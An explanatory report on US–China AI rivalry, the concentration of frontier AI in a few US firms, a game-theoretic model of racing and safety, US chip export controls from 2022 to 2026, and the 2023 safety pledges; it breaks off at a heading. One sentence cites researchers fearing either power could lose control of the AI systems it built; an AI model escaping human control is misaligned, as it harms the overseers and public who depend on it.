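# US–China competition, US companies and the making of international AI safety rules

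## Two rival states, a few US firms, and what it means to lead on AI safety rules

AI safety rules are laws, standards and pledges meant to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Some are binding and many are voluntary. Most date from 2022 or later, when the United States and China were competing to lead in AI. The most contested rules concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the work of building them. Only a few companies can build these models, and most of the leading ones are American. A government that wants safer frontier models therefore has to deal with both the US–China rivalry and a few firms under US jurisdiction.

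Who led on the rules under those conditions? There is no single answer, because people use "leading" for quite different things.

A state has agenda leadership when it brings other states together and decides what they discuss. The United Kingdom had it in November 2023, when it hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, although it builds very few leading models. *Beyond the AI arms race* (Turbov, 2026) treats convening as a form of power that a ranking of states by technology would leave out. Its example is the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, which has more influence on AI governance than its technological capacity would suggest because it hosts meetings where it can engage with American, Chinese and Indian initiatives on its own terms.

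Legal leadership means being first to adopt binding rules. China has a claim to it because, after its 2017 national AI plan, the government issued separate regulations on algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI. Emmie Hine traces these regulations in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *AI's Great Power Paradox*.

Practical leadership belongs to whoever sets the practices that frontier developers follow, and that is often a company. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size, amount of training data or training time of several of their largest models, according to the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI. This limits what outside researchers in both the US and China can check, including safety claims.

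### How concentrated frontier AI is

Counts of models show the least concentration. For 2025 Stanford HAI lists 50 notable models from the United States, 30 from China, 5 from South Korea and one each from the United Kingdom, France, Canada and Hong Kong. The data come from Epoch AI, a research organisation whose staff select models by hand for state-of-the-art performance, historical importance or heavy citation, so the list is far from complete. A model is assigned to a country if the paper introducing it has at least one author at an institution there, so a model with authors in two countries can count twice.

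Companies working on their own made 87 of the year's 95 notable models, or 91.6%. Universities made one. Five US companies had 46 entries: OpenAI had 19, Google 12, Anthropic 7, xAI 5 and Meta 3. The Chinese entries were spread over more companies, with 11 from Alibaba, 4 from DeepSeek, and 3 each from ByteDance, Moonshot and Z.ai. Minor models and flagships count equally, so these tallies are more useful for judging who is active than who is ahead.

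The gap in private investment is much wider. Lynch (2026), in *Inside the AI Index*, puts private AI investment in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to 1. That probably overstates the difference, because it leaves out Chinese government guidance funds. These state-initiated investment vehicles put an estimated $912 billion into many industries between 2000 and 2023, including AI, though nobody has a reliable figure for AI's share.

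Compute means the specialised chips and data centres that developers use to train and run models. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, the largest cloud and data-centre companies (known as hyperscalers), owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Its researchers add up chips from Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon and use each chip's peak speed to convert the total into equivalents of a single Nvidia chip, the H100. Real performance varies with the task, and the data do not cover every owner.

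Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. The Chinese share is uncertain because smuggled chips may make up roughly a third of China's compute, and that estimate has a very wide range.

Owning chips is also different from using them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the chips they use. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) tentatively estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the frontier labs inside Google and Meta together had access to less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, with OpenAI alone at 10 to 15%. The rest probably went to recommender systems, smaller developers, and models for images, biology or robotics. The 71% therefore measures who controls the supply and is a poor guide to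 how much of it goes into frontier models.

A rule about frontier AI works only if a few US companies follow it, either by choice or because a government makes them. The British government can convene talks, the European Union can set conditions on what companies sell in its market, and the Chinese government can bind Alibaba and DeepSeek. Only the US government has direct domestic authority over most of the leading developers. But it also depends on others, since one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip.

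### How far behind China is

Arguments for and against safety rules often depend on the size of the US lead over China, and published estimates of that lead differ widely. Much of the disagreement arises because the estimates use different units.

The US lead looks smallest in a performance ranking, where Lynch reports that the best US model, from Anthropic, led the best Chinese one by 2.7% as of March 2026. US and Chinese models had traded places at the top several times since early 2025. The percentage depends on where the scale begins. A 27-point lead is 2.7% if the runner-up has 1,000 points and 27% if it has 100, though the difference in ability may be the same in both cases. The figure also comes from one leaderboard in one month.

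Epoch AI and the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measure the gap in months instead. They count how long the first Chinese model took to match a level of performance that a US model reached on a known date. How many months a percentage gap represents depends on how fast the top score is rising. If it rises by 1% a month, a gap of 2.7% amounts to a little under three months, but if it rises by a third of a per cent a month, the same gap amounts to about eight months. A lag in months can be fully measured only once the follower has caught up, so the lag behind the newest US models is not yet known.

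The choice of test also matters. Chinese developers can close part of a gap through distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs to copy some of its ability. A model that has caught up this way on a public test may still trail on work the test doesn't cover. All such comparisons also leave out models that companies keep in-house, because outsiders can't try them.

Officials usually give judgements without stating a method, and analysts often do too. A writer on Chinese technology for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, puts China behind the United States "but not by years". The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from chips and finds a tenfold US advantage that is still growing. On revenue, Epoch AI finds that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn together.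 These claims are compatible, because China can be close in what its best models do and far behind in how many it can train, run and sell. People will cite the leaderboard to argue that the United States is about to lose its lead, or compute to argue that it has time for safety rules.

### Two opposed arguments from rivalry

Most people who invoke China in a debate about safety rules make one of two arguments, and the two point in opposite directions.

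One argument is that rules slow a country down. Developers must spend time and money on tests, reporting duties and liability. If the rival does not impose the same requirements, the regulated country falls behind, and it may never catch up if frontier AI confers a lasting military and economic advantage. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, argued along these lines in an essay against AI safety regulation. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts that he named Chinese dominance as "the single greatest risk of AI". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) finds versions of the argument in both countries, most plainly among US politicians. According to the paper, the argument makes domestic regulation less ambitious and reduces international initiatives to statements of principle.

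The argument holds only if the burden of safety rules is large and one-sided, and there are reasons to doubt both. Astral Codex Ten accepts that there is a race but argues that safety rules would not make the United States lose it, given the US lead in compute. China also regulates its own developers, so a US safety law would not leave only one side regulated, though Chinese rules may be easier or harder to comply with than Western ones.

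The opposite argument is that a country which writes no rules lets its rival write them. Early frameworks become the baseline for judging later proposals. Turbov cites the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. The principles were non-binding in 2019, and by 2024 the G20 had endorsed them as a baseline and national strategies referred to them. In July 2025, the United States published its AI Action Plan, with "Winning the Race" in the title. Days later, China published a Global AI Governance Action Plan that proposed a system built through the United Nations and help for developing countries. Hine, writing for the Australian Institute of International Affairs, interprets the Chinese plan as a challenge to the United States to take part or look like an obstructionist.

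A government can hold both views if it believes that standards spread with products. Transformer quotes Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, warning against letting any other nation set the global standard. In the same article, David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, defines victory as a world that runs on American technology. Together, these statements amount to a strategy of leading in practice without leading in law, in which US firms spread their own norms abroad through their chips and models and Congress need not pass anything. The United States loses little influence by regulating lightly if other governments adopt whatever their suppliers already do, but it loses a good deal if they copy texts that other states have drafted.

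### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of how competition might erode safety. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute published it long before the present rivalry. In the model, several teams, which can be companies or countries, compete to build the first truly powerful AI.

Each team has a capability, c, which the model draws at random between 0 and some maximum, µ. Each team then chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so adding safety lowers the score by the same amount, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A higher µ represents a technology in which skill matters more to the outcome and cutting corners on safety helps less.

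Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The teams settle into a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

The last ingredient is information, and here a worked example helps. Take two teams with e = 1 and µ = 2.

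In the first case, neither team knows any capability, even its own. If a team reduces its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and each extra win is worth s × e to it. But it would have won half the time anyway, and those wins now carry an added risk of ε. The gain equals the loss when s = µ/(2e), which is 1 in this example, so both teams choose complete safety and the risk of disaster is zero.

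When each team knows its own capability but not the other's, a weak team sees that it will probably lose on skill, so it takes risks. In equilibrium, a team with capability x picks a safety level of x/2, so a team at 1.5 picks 0.75 and a team at 0.4 picks 0.2. Averaged over all possible draws of capability, the risk of disaster is 33%.

In the final case, both teams know both capabilities, and the leader's choice depends only on the gap between them. The leader keeps as much safety as it can without making it worthwhile for the follower to overtake it by cutting corners. At e = 1, that amount equals the gap. With capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2, the leader's safety falls to 0.3 and the risk of disaster is 70%. The same leader would have run a risk of 25% if it hadn't known its rival's capability. A leader ahead by 1 or more can choose complete safety, which lowers the average risk, but the average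 is still 42%.

| What the teams know | Risk of disaster, e = 1, µ = 2 | Risk of disaster, e = 0.5, µ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 0% | 0% |
| Their own only | 33% | 56% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 42% |

More information about rivals can thus raise the risk. But the right-hand column shows that when enmity is milder and the technology rewards corner-cutting more, two teams that can see each other are safer than two that each know only about themselves. Armstrong and colleagues claim in their abstract that danger rises with knowledge in all cases, but their own formulas do not support a claim that strong. Their other results are less surprising. Lower enmity always reduces the risk, and adding teams increases it in most settings, so they favour mergers, shared technology and agreements.

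Competitors who read leaderboards and estimates of how many months apart they are come close to the model's full-information case. In that case, a narrow gap makes the leader careless. If the model is any guide, news that China has nearly caught up puts pressure on US companies to take less care over safety.

The model contains no government, but one can be added to the example. If the government requires complete safety of both teams, the more capable team still wins, now with no risk. If it requires complete safety of the leader alone, the leader's score drops to 0.5, and the follower, with a capability of 1.2, can win with a safety level just under 0.7. The risk of disaster then falls from 70% to about 30%, but the rival wins. Whether that is an improvement depends on enmity. A neutral country would welcome it, but a leader that considers its rival's success as bad as a disaster has no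 good outcome left. This is the purest form of the argument that rules slow a country down.

### Whether there is a race

Critics of the race framing dispute the premise. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) examined the risks of both an actual race and talk of one, which could do harm before anyone was racing. A leading example was cutting corners on safety.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, went further in 2025. In a passage that *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes at length, he argues that the story of a US–China race for global dominance began as a fiction and in important ways remains one. A race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and the strong form of the story comes almost exclusively from the West. In The Wire China, he and Kristy Loke argue that China is not racing towards artificial general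 intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or outperform people at most cognitive tasks. They say that US companies are racing each other to build it.

China does not appear to be making an all-out push for AGI. Transformer notes that the AI+ Initiative, China's main blueprint for national AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence and concentrates on spreading AI through the economy. The government has made no concerted effort to pool compute, which a state-led push for AGI would need. The Chinese developer Zhipu (now Z.ai) raised about $2 billion across its funding rounds and stock-market listing, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI.

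An essay in Lawfare makes another argument against the race metaphor, which is that competition in AI has no finish line, because military capabilities keep accumulating and knowledge leaks quickly between competitors. If that is right, it also weakens the model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which the first team to finish takes everything, because a lead that lasts only a few months justifies giving up less safety.

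The critics also argue that AI companies benefit from talk of a race with China. Transformer reports that in 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had begun an AGI "Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Commercial interest is surely part of the explanation, but it cannot be all of it, because the companies disagree about what a race requires. Anthropic has asked for tighter limits on chip sales to China, and Nvidia has fought them. *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative* (He and Heeks) puts more weight on governments, whose officials and advisers came to see AI as a matter of national security because the same systems have civilian and military uses.

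Those who think the race is real have several replies. China announced in 2017 that it aimed to be a world leader in AI by 2030. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI, and the five-year plan of March 2026 cautiously mentions exploring paths towards it. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner expects the Communist Party to recognise the importance of AGI at some point, and China's models are already close enough to the frontier that it would not start far behind. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warns that China could surpass the United States economically and militarily if it built powerful AI first. That danger does not depend on whether Beijing calls its effort a race. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House and the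 research institute RAND, predicts that the competition will intensify. In one of the papers, Sarah Kreps argues that faster development could even make relations between the powers more stable.

The two camps disagree less than their rhetoric suggests. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke concede in The Wire China that competition between the two countries is inevitable for now, in AI as elsewhere. But they deny that China has a national drive for AGI, and on the public record they have the better case. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung still concluded in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026) that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. They fear that the United States could provoke it into doing so, and that either side might then be overtaken, stumble into war or lose control of the systems it had built. However, public plans are weak evidence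 about secret ones. The critical literature also comes from a small group of writers. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote or co-wrote most of the work cited here, including the paper behind the Transformer article. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which had already argued the point, shares two authors with the 2026 paper.

Knowing what Beijing intends would not tell us how the rivalry affected safety rules. In the model, teams know how strong their rivals are, but governments and companies act on what they believe. A leader who wrongly thinks the follower is close will give up as much safety as one who is right. Washington may have refused a rule because it sincerely but mistakenly feared China, or because companies lobbied against the rule and China was a convenient excuse. Outsiders can find it hard to tell which.

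## US chip export controls on China, 2022 to 2026

Since October 2022 the United States has used export controls to try to limit how much compute China can acquire. These controls require a licence before certain goods, software or technology may go to foreign countries or persons. The stated aim was to slow China's military modernisation. The controls are not AI safety rules, because they don't govern how models are tested or when they are withheld. They do, however, affect any safety rule that needs China's agreement. A country that controls the supply of chips can offer access in return for commitments, but denying access can also convince the other country that talk of safety is a pretext.

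### How the controls work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, decides which chips need a licence. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised thresholds it had introduced on 7 October 2022.

Under the 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence for China if it exceeded both of two limits. The first was a processing performance of 4,800, calculated as trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers the chip works with. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives 4,992, just over the limit. The second was a speed of 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips, which matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips at once. Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, kept selling to China by cutting this speed to 400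 gigabytes per second in its A800 and H800, whose processors were as fast as those in the original chips.

In October 2023 BIS stopped using link speed to decide which chips needed a licence. Any chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more now needed one, as did chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more if they packed enough performance into each square millimetre. Without this density test, a company could have sold several small chips that together did the work of a large one. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* uses the term "gray zone" for chips below these limits that exporters could sell only after notifying BIS. Nvidia responded with the H20, whose TPP and density were both slightly too low for the gray zone.

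| Nvidia chip | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | October 2022 rule | October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Licence | Licence |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No licence | Licence |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | Licence | Licence |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | No licence | Licence |
| H20 | about 2,370 | 900 | Not yet on sale | No licence until April 2025 |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 900 | Not yet on sale | Licence |

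Companies can still export chips that require a licence if US officials approve the application. How restrictive the controls are depends heavily on whether officials start from a presumption of denial or judge each case on its merits. The United States also claims authority over foreign-made goods that depend on US technology, including the chips that TSMC makes for Nvidia. The 2023 revision extended the licence requirement to 43 countries to make resale harder.

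Limits on finished chips would achieve little if China could easily make its own, so the 2022 rule also restricted the tools for making advanced chips and barred Americans from helping Chinese factories that produce them. Washington needed allies because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and Japanese firms supply many of the other tools. The Dutch and Japanese governments introduced their own licensing requirements in 2023. That October the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its list of tools, apparently to match theirs, according to Mondaq. In December 2024 BIS claimed authority over more foreign-made tools in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), with exemptions for Japan and the Netherlands. The rule also restricted the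 high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need.

Allied controls still allow a good deal of trade with China. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its revenue in 2026.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration tried to manage chip sales worldwide with its AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 close allies could buy almost freely, while China, Russia and other countries under a US arms embargo remained shut out. Every other country, including India, Singapore and several members of the European Union, faced a national ceiling equivalent to about 50,000 H100 chips up to 2027, though companies that met US security standards could obtain more. The rule also covered the weights of the most capable closed models.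 Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who wants to run a copy needs them.

FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips* reports that officials justified the rule partly by the danger that malicious actors would use AI for chemical or biological weapons and cyberattacks. No other chip control came as close to being an AI safety rule. Foreign buyers would have had to accept American conditions to get American chips, giving Washington practical leadership over data centres worldwide without negotiating a treaty. But the conditions were mostly meant to prevent theft and resale, and they would not have required developers to test anything before release.

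Industry criticised the rule immediately. Ned Finkle, Nvidia's vice president of government affairs, said that it "would do nothing to enhance U.S. security", and a trade group for software and AI companies urged the incoming Trump administration to withdraw it. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the rule, BIS announced that it would not enforce it and would replace it "in the future". BIS also warned in the announcement that using certain Huawei chips could violate US law, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. The United States thus gave up its broadest claim to set conditions for foreign buyers, and the replacement took eighteen months.

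### The H20 and the H200

Policy on sales to China changed even faster. In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that the H20 would need a licence after all. *Nvidia will stop including China in its forecasts* (Stewart and Eadicicco, 2025) reports that in a single quarter Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion on unsold stock and missed out on another $2.5 billion in revenue. In July, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Donald Trump, the administration said it would allow sales again. "I don't think I changed his mind," Huang said in The Independent's *Nvidia CEO downplays role in lifting US ban on chip sales*, pointing to the trade talks between the two governments. The next month Nvidia agreed to pay the US government 15% of its revenue from AI chips sold in China. Such a payment does not make a chip less useful to the Chinese military, so the deal weakened the claim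 that security alone decided what Nvidia could sell.

In December 2025, after further trade negotiations, Trump approved exports of the H200, a far more powerful chip, in exchange for 25% of each sale. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made this policy in January by moving such chips to case-by-case review. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), the conditions were that shipments to China not exceed half the quantity sold to US customers for domestic use, that a third party test the chips in the United States, and that Chinese buyers screen their own customers.

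Radar Online's *Republican Congressman Sounds Alarm Over Trump's Nvidia Chip Sales* (2026) reports that Washington approved 879,868 chips for sale to China from December 2025 to May 2026, citing licensing records that the chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee released. Radar Online is a tabloid and a weak source for such an exact number, but other reports also describe approvals in the hundreds of thousands.

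Very few of these chips reached the Chinese mainland. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived in mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 soon afterwards. By November some 600,000 were sitting in Hong Kong, according to two unnamed people in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*.

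A stockpile of 600,000 chips is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. The company reported $2.4 billion in sales of licensed chips to China for the quarter to October 2026. If it had sold all 600,000 in that quarter, each would have brought in only $4,000, far less than an H200 costs. Either Nvidia booked much of the revenue in other quarters or the stockpile is smaller than the two people believe.

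The H200s were waiting for permission from Beijing. China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, approves each purchase separately and lets in limited batches. Tom's Hardware's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* notes that the agency's methods closely resemble the American ones, with quantity caps and conditions on where the chips may go.

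### Nvidia and Anthropic

US companies pushed for opposite policies, and Nvidia wanted to sell to China. Customers with headquarters in China provided $7.9 billion of its revenue in the quarter to July 2026, about 8% of the total, according to Observer's *Jensen Huang’s Exit Silences the Loudest Voice in U.S.-China Chip Policy* (2026). Nvidia's Jensen Huang thinks the Chinese market for AI chips could grow to about $50 billion. He argues publicly that controls help China's own chipmakers, because customers who can't buy from Nvidia will fund Huawei's improvement instead. In an interview that Business Today's *Nvidia's China dilemma* quotes, he also said that anyone who cares about AI safety "must open dialogues".

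Anthropic wanted stricter controls. Its chief executive, Amodei, argued in January 2025 that access to chips would decide whether China could match the United States at the frontier of AI. That spring the company asked the administration to keep the Diffusion Rule and reduce the number of chips middle-tier countries could buy without a licence. Nvidia replied that US firms should innovate rather than tell "tall tales" about smuggling. A year later Amodei compared selling H200s to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. He presents this as a matter of security, and may well believe it, but a chip shortage in China also holds back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

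Nvidia won most of the disputes over export controls up to the autumn of 2026. The Trump administration dropped the Diffusion Rule and permitted sales of the H20 and H200 to China. In late 2025, with White House backing, Nvidia led a successful campaign against the GAIN AI Act, a bill that would have given US buyers first claim on advanced chips. Lobbying only partly explains these outcomes. The H20 and H200 decisions both came amid trade talks with Beijing, and Trump never granted Nvidia's request to sell its newer Blackwell chips to China.

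The balance shifted after Huang resigned on 12 November, following reports of his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials were investigating over possible chip smuggling. No public evidence shows that he broke export rules, and the board reinstated him 11 days later after Trump lobbied it. But *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes how critics in both parties used the episode to press for tighter controls. Nvidia meanwhile stopped shipping licensed data-centre chips to China without giving a reason. By early December congressional leaders had agreed to attach three bills on chips and chipmaking tools to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Eastland says the White House usually seeks changes at this stage, but the three bills came through almost unchanged.

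### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company that couldn't buy a Blackwell chip could still rent time on one in Malaysia. The 2023 rule barred exports to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" based in China, but it did not expressly mention renting. Data centres multiplied in South-East Asia to serve Chinese customers. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027.

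BIS issued a rule on access to data centres on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives companies based in China or other embargoed countries access to more than 12 million TPP in total. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 750 of them, far fewer than frontier training uses. Data centres that already exceed the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule exempts computing for recommender systems, such as those that rank products or videos, if the exporter reports it.

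BIS now also requires a licence for sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because it considers resale to China from these countries especially likely. Buyers with a US parent company are exempt if their supplier reports each month. Amazon can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian company can. But if Amazon rents the chips to Chinese customers, the 12-million limit applies to it as well.

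The legal basis is open to challenge. BIS had advised that its rules did not cover renting out computing capacity, and it had supported a bill to extend its powers. The bill never became law, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes. BIS nevertheless maintains that some of this renting has been illegal since 2023, a claim that National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) treats with open disbelief. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed the drafting, which WilmerHale takes as evidence of a split within the government.

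The Nvidia scandal may have hastened the rule's publication, but BIS must have started drafting it before the scandal led to a resignation, because the rule is 132 pages long and came out only four days afterwards. BIS had also been moving in this direction since at least May, when it confirmed that Chinese companies' foreign offices also need licences for advanced chips.

### The effect on Chinese AI

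China's own chip production is still small. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that this figure could fall to about 1% by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory. The December 2024 restriction on memory may therefore matter as much as the better-known limits on processors. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Huawei overtook Nvidia as China's main source of AI compute, but largely because Nvidia's official exports had paused.

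Other evidence suggests a real shortage. In a leaked transcript of an investor meeting, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said he had wanted 200,000 Huawei chips to train a frontier model but received 16,000. DeepSeek has not confirmed that the transcript is genuine. Reported prices, if accurate, are harder to dispute. In October 2026 a server with eight H200s was on offer in mainland China for more than six million yuan (about $900,000), three times the price a year earlier.

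Smuggling has relieved part of the shortage. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Part of the evidence is a gap in trade records. China recorded $3.8 billion in server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion in exports to China. An H200 has about the same TPP as an H100. If the records of US approvals are accurate, Washington therefore licensed more compute for China in six months than smugglers had probably delivered in all the years before.

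Some of the newest Chinese models may also have been trained on chips that the United States never allowed into China. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China* describes a study of the published weights of leading Chinese models, which found numerical patterns that suggest training on Blackwell hardware. Even if the method is sound, the weights cannot show whether the developers smuggled the chips or rented them in another country.

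Both critics and supporters of the controls cite DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that came close to OpenAI's best public reasoning model on many tests of mathematics and coding. Critics say it proved that the controls had failed. But DeepSeek reported training the underlying base model on 2,048 H800s, the chips Nvidia had designed to fit under the 2022 limits. R1 therefore shows what a skilled team could do with chips that the first rule allowed, but it is weaker evidence about the revised rule. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in 2024 that his company's main problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. The controls may have encouraged DeepSeek to use its chips more efficiently, but US developers can copy efficient methods and apply them to far more compute.

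Another explanation for R1 was distillation. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had used its models' outputs. DeepSeek denied copying OpenAI's reasoning examples, but accepted that web pages in its training data might contain text from OpenAI's models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. It attributed only around 150,000 of those exchanges to DeepSeek.

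The accusations come from companies that compete with the accused, and outsiders can't inspect the account records. If the accusations are true, distillation offers a partial way around chip controls. Anthropic argues that distillation makes the controls more necessary, since large-scale copying also takes chips. That is plausible, but the argument is less convincing because Anthropic stands to gain from the controls.

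The export controls have made compute scarcer and more expensive in China and have probably slowed the training of its largest models. They have not kept Chinese developers far from the frontier, and nobody can say with confidence how advanced their models would be if Nvidia had sold to them freely.

### Leverage or containment

Supporters of the controls sometimes argue that China's shortage of chips gives Washington leverage over future rules, because the US could offer chips in return for commitments on safety. The shortage makes that idea somewhat plausible. When the remote-access rule appeared, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said it "sets everyone back in China".

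There is no public record of Washington making such an offer, though. It has traded chips for other things. The H200 approval followed trade negotiations and gave the Treasury a share of sales. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its restrictions to companies majority-owned by firms on its blacklist, and China retaliated with controls on rare earths, minerals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. After Trump met Xi Jinping that autumn, BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) suspended that extension for a year. China evidently has leverage too, which it used in the trade dispute.

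The H200 episode weakens the case further. Beijing left hundreds of thousands of American chips in Hong Kong, which it would hardly have done if it were desperate for them. It seems willing to accept slower progress to depend less on a supplier whose government changed its policy in April, July and December of a single year. A promise of chips is worth little to Beijing if it expects the next administration or the next scandal to cancel it.

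Chinese leaders may privately distrust American motives, but their public conduct does not support the opposite reading, that the controls closed off talks by persuading Beijing that safety talk serves containment. Chinese officials do describe the chip rules themselves as containment. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that after the November rule, a foreign ministry spokesperson accused Washington of overstretching the concept of national security and suppressing Chinese industry. But he was complaining about security, trade and US jurisdiction abroad, and did not accuse Washington of using AI safety as a cover. The Diffusion Rule would have been a better target for that accusation, since it combined warnings about biological weapons with a tier that excluded China. Beijing also kept discussing AI safety. On the day the November rule took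 effect, Xi told Trump that their countries should coordinate on AI safety risks, according to Global Times (2026).

The case that the controls pushed China towards self-reliance is stronger, although China was subsidising its chip industry and had set targets for domestic production years before October 2022. The controls gave the government a new argument for making reluctant customers buy Chinese chips. Internet companies that preferred Nvidia now had to take seriously the risk that supplies would stop, and Beijing barred state-funded data centres from using foreign AI chips. Beijing has also begun to imitate the American system of export controls. In October 2026 two ministries proposed prohibiting or licensing exports of 23 AI technologies, including certain kinds of AI agents and tools for finding software vulnerabilities, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten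 Restrictions* (2026).

China remains far from self-sufficient in chips, so Washington could still offer to supply them. It would have to persuade Beijing that the supply would continue and overcome a Congress that opposes sending any.

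## The 2023 company pledges and the Bletchley and Seoul summits

While the US government was tightening its chip controls in 2023, it was also asking companies for promises about AI safety. Seven American companies made such promises at the White House on 21 July. Over the next ten months, some of these promises reappeared in a code of conduct from the G7 (a group of seven rich democracies), a US executive order and the agreements from the international summits at Bletchley and Seoul. A Chinese company signed the Seoul agreement.

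| Text | Date | Addressed to | What it asked for | China's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | July 2023 | 7 US companies, later 16 companies | Eight promises on testing, security and disclosure | None |
| Hiroshima code | October 2023 | Any developer of advanced AI | 11 voluntary actions | None |
| Executive Order 14110 | October 2023 | Companies under US jurisdiction | Mandatory reports on very large models and computing clusters | None |
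| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Joint research and national policies on frontier risks | Agreed to it |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments | May 2024 | 16 companies, later 20 | Published frameworks with limits on acceptable risk | 1 company signed, later 3 |

### The White House commitments

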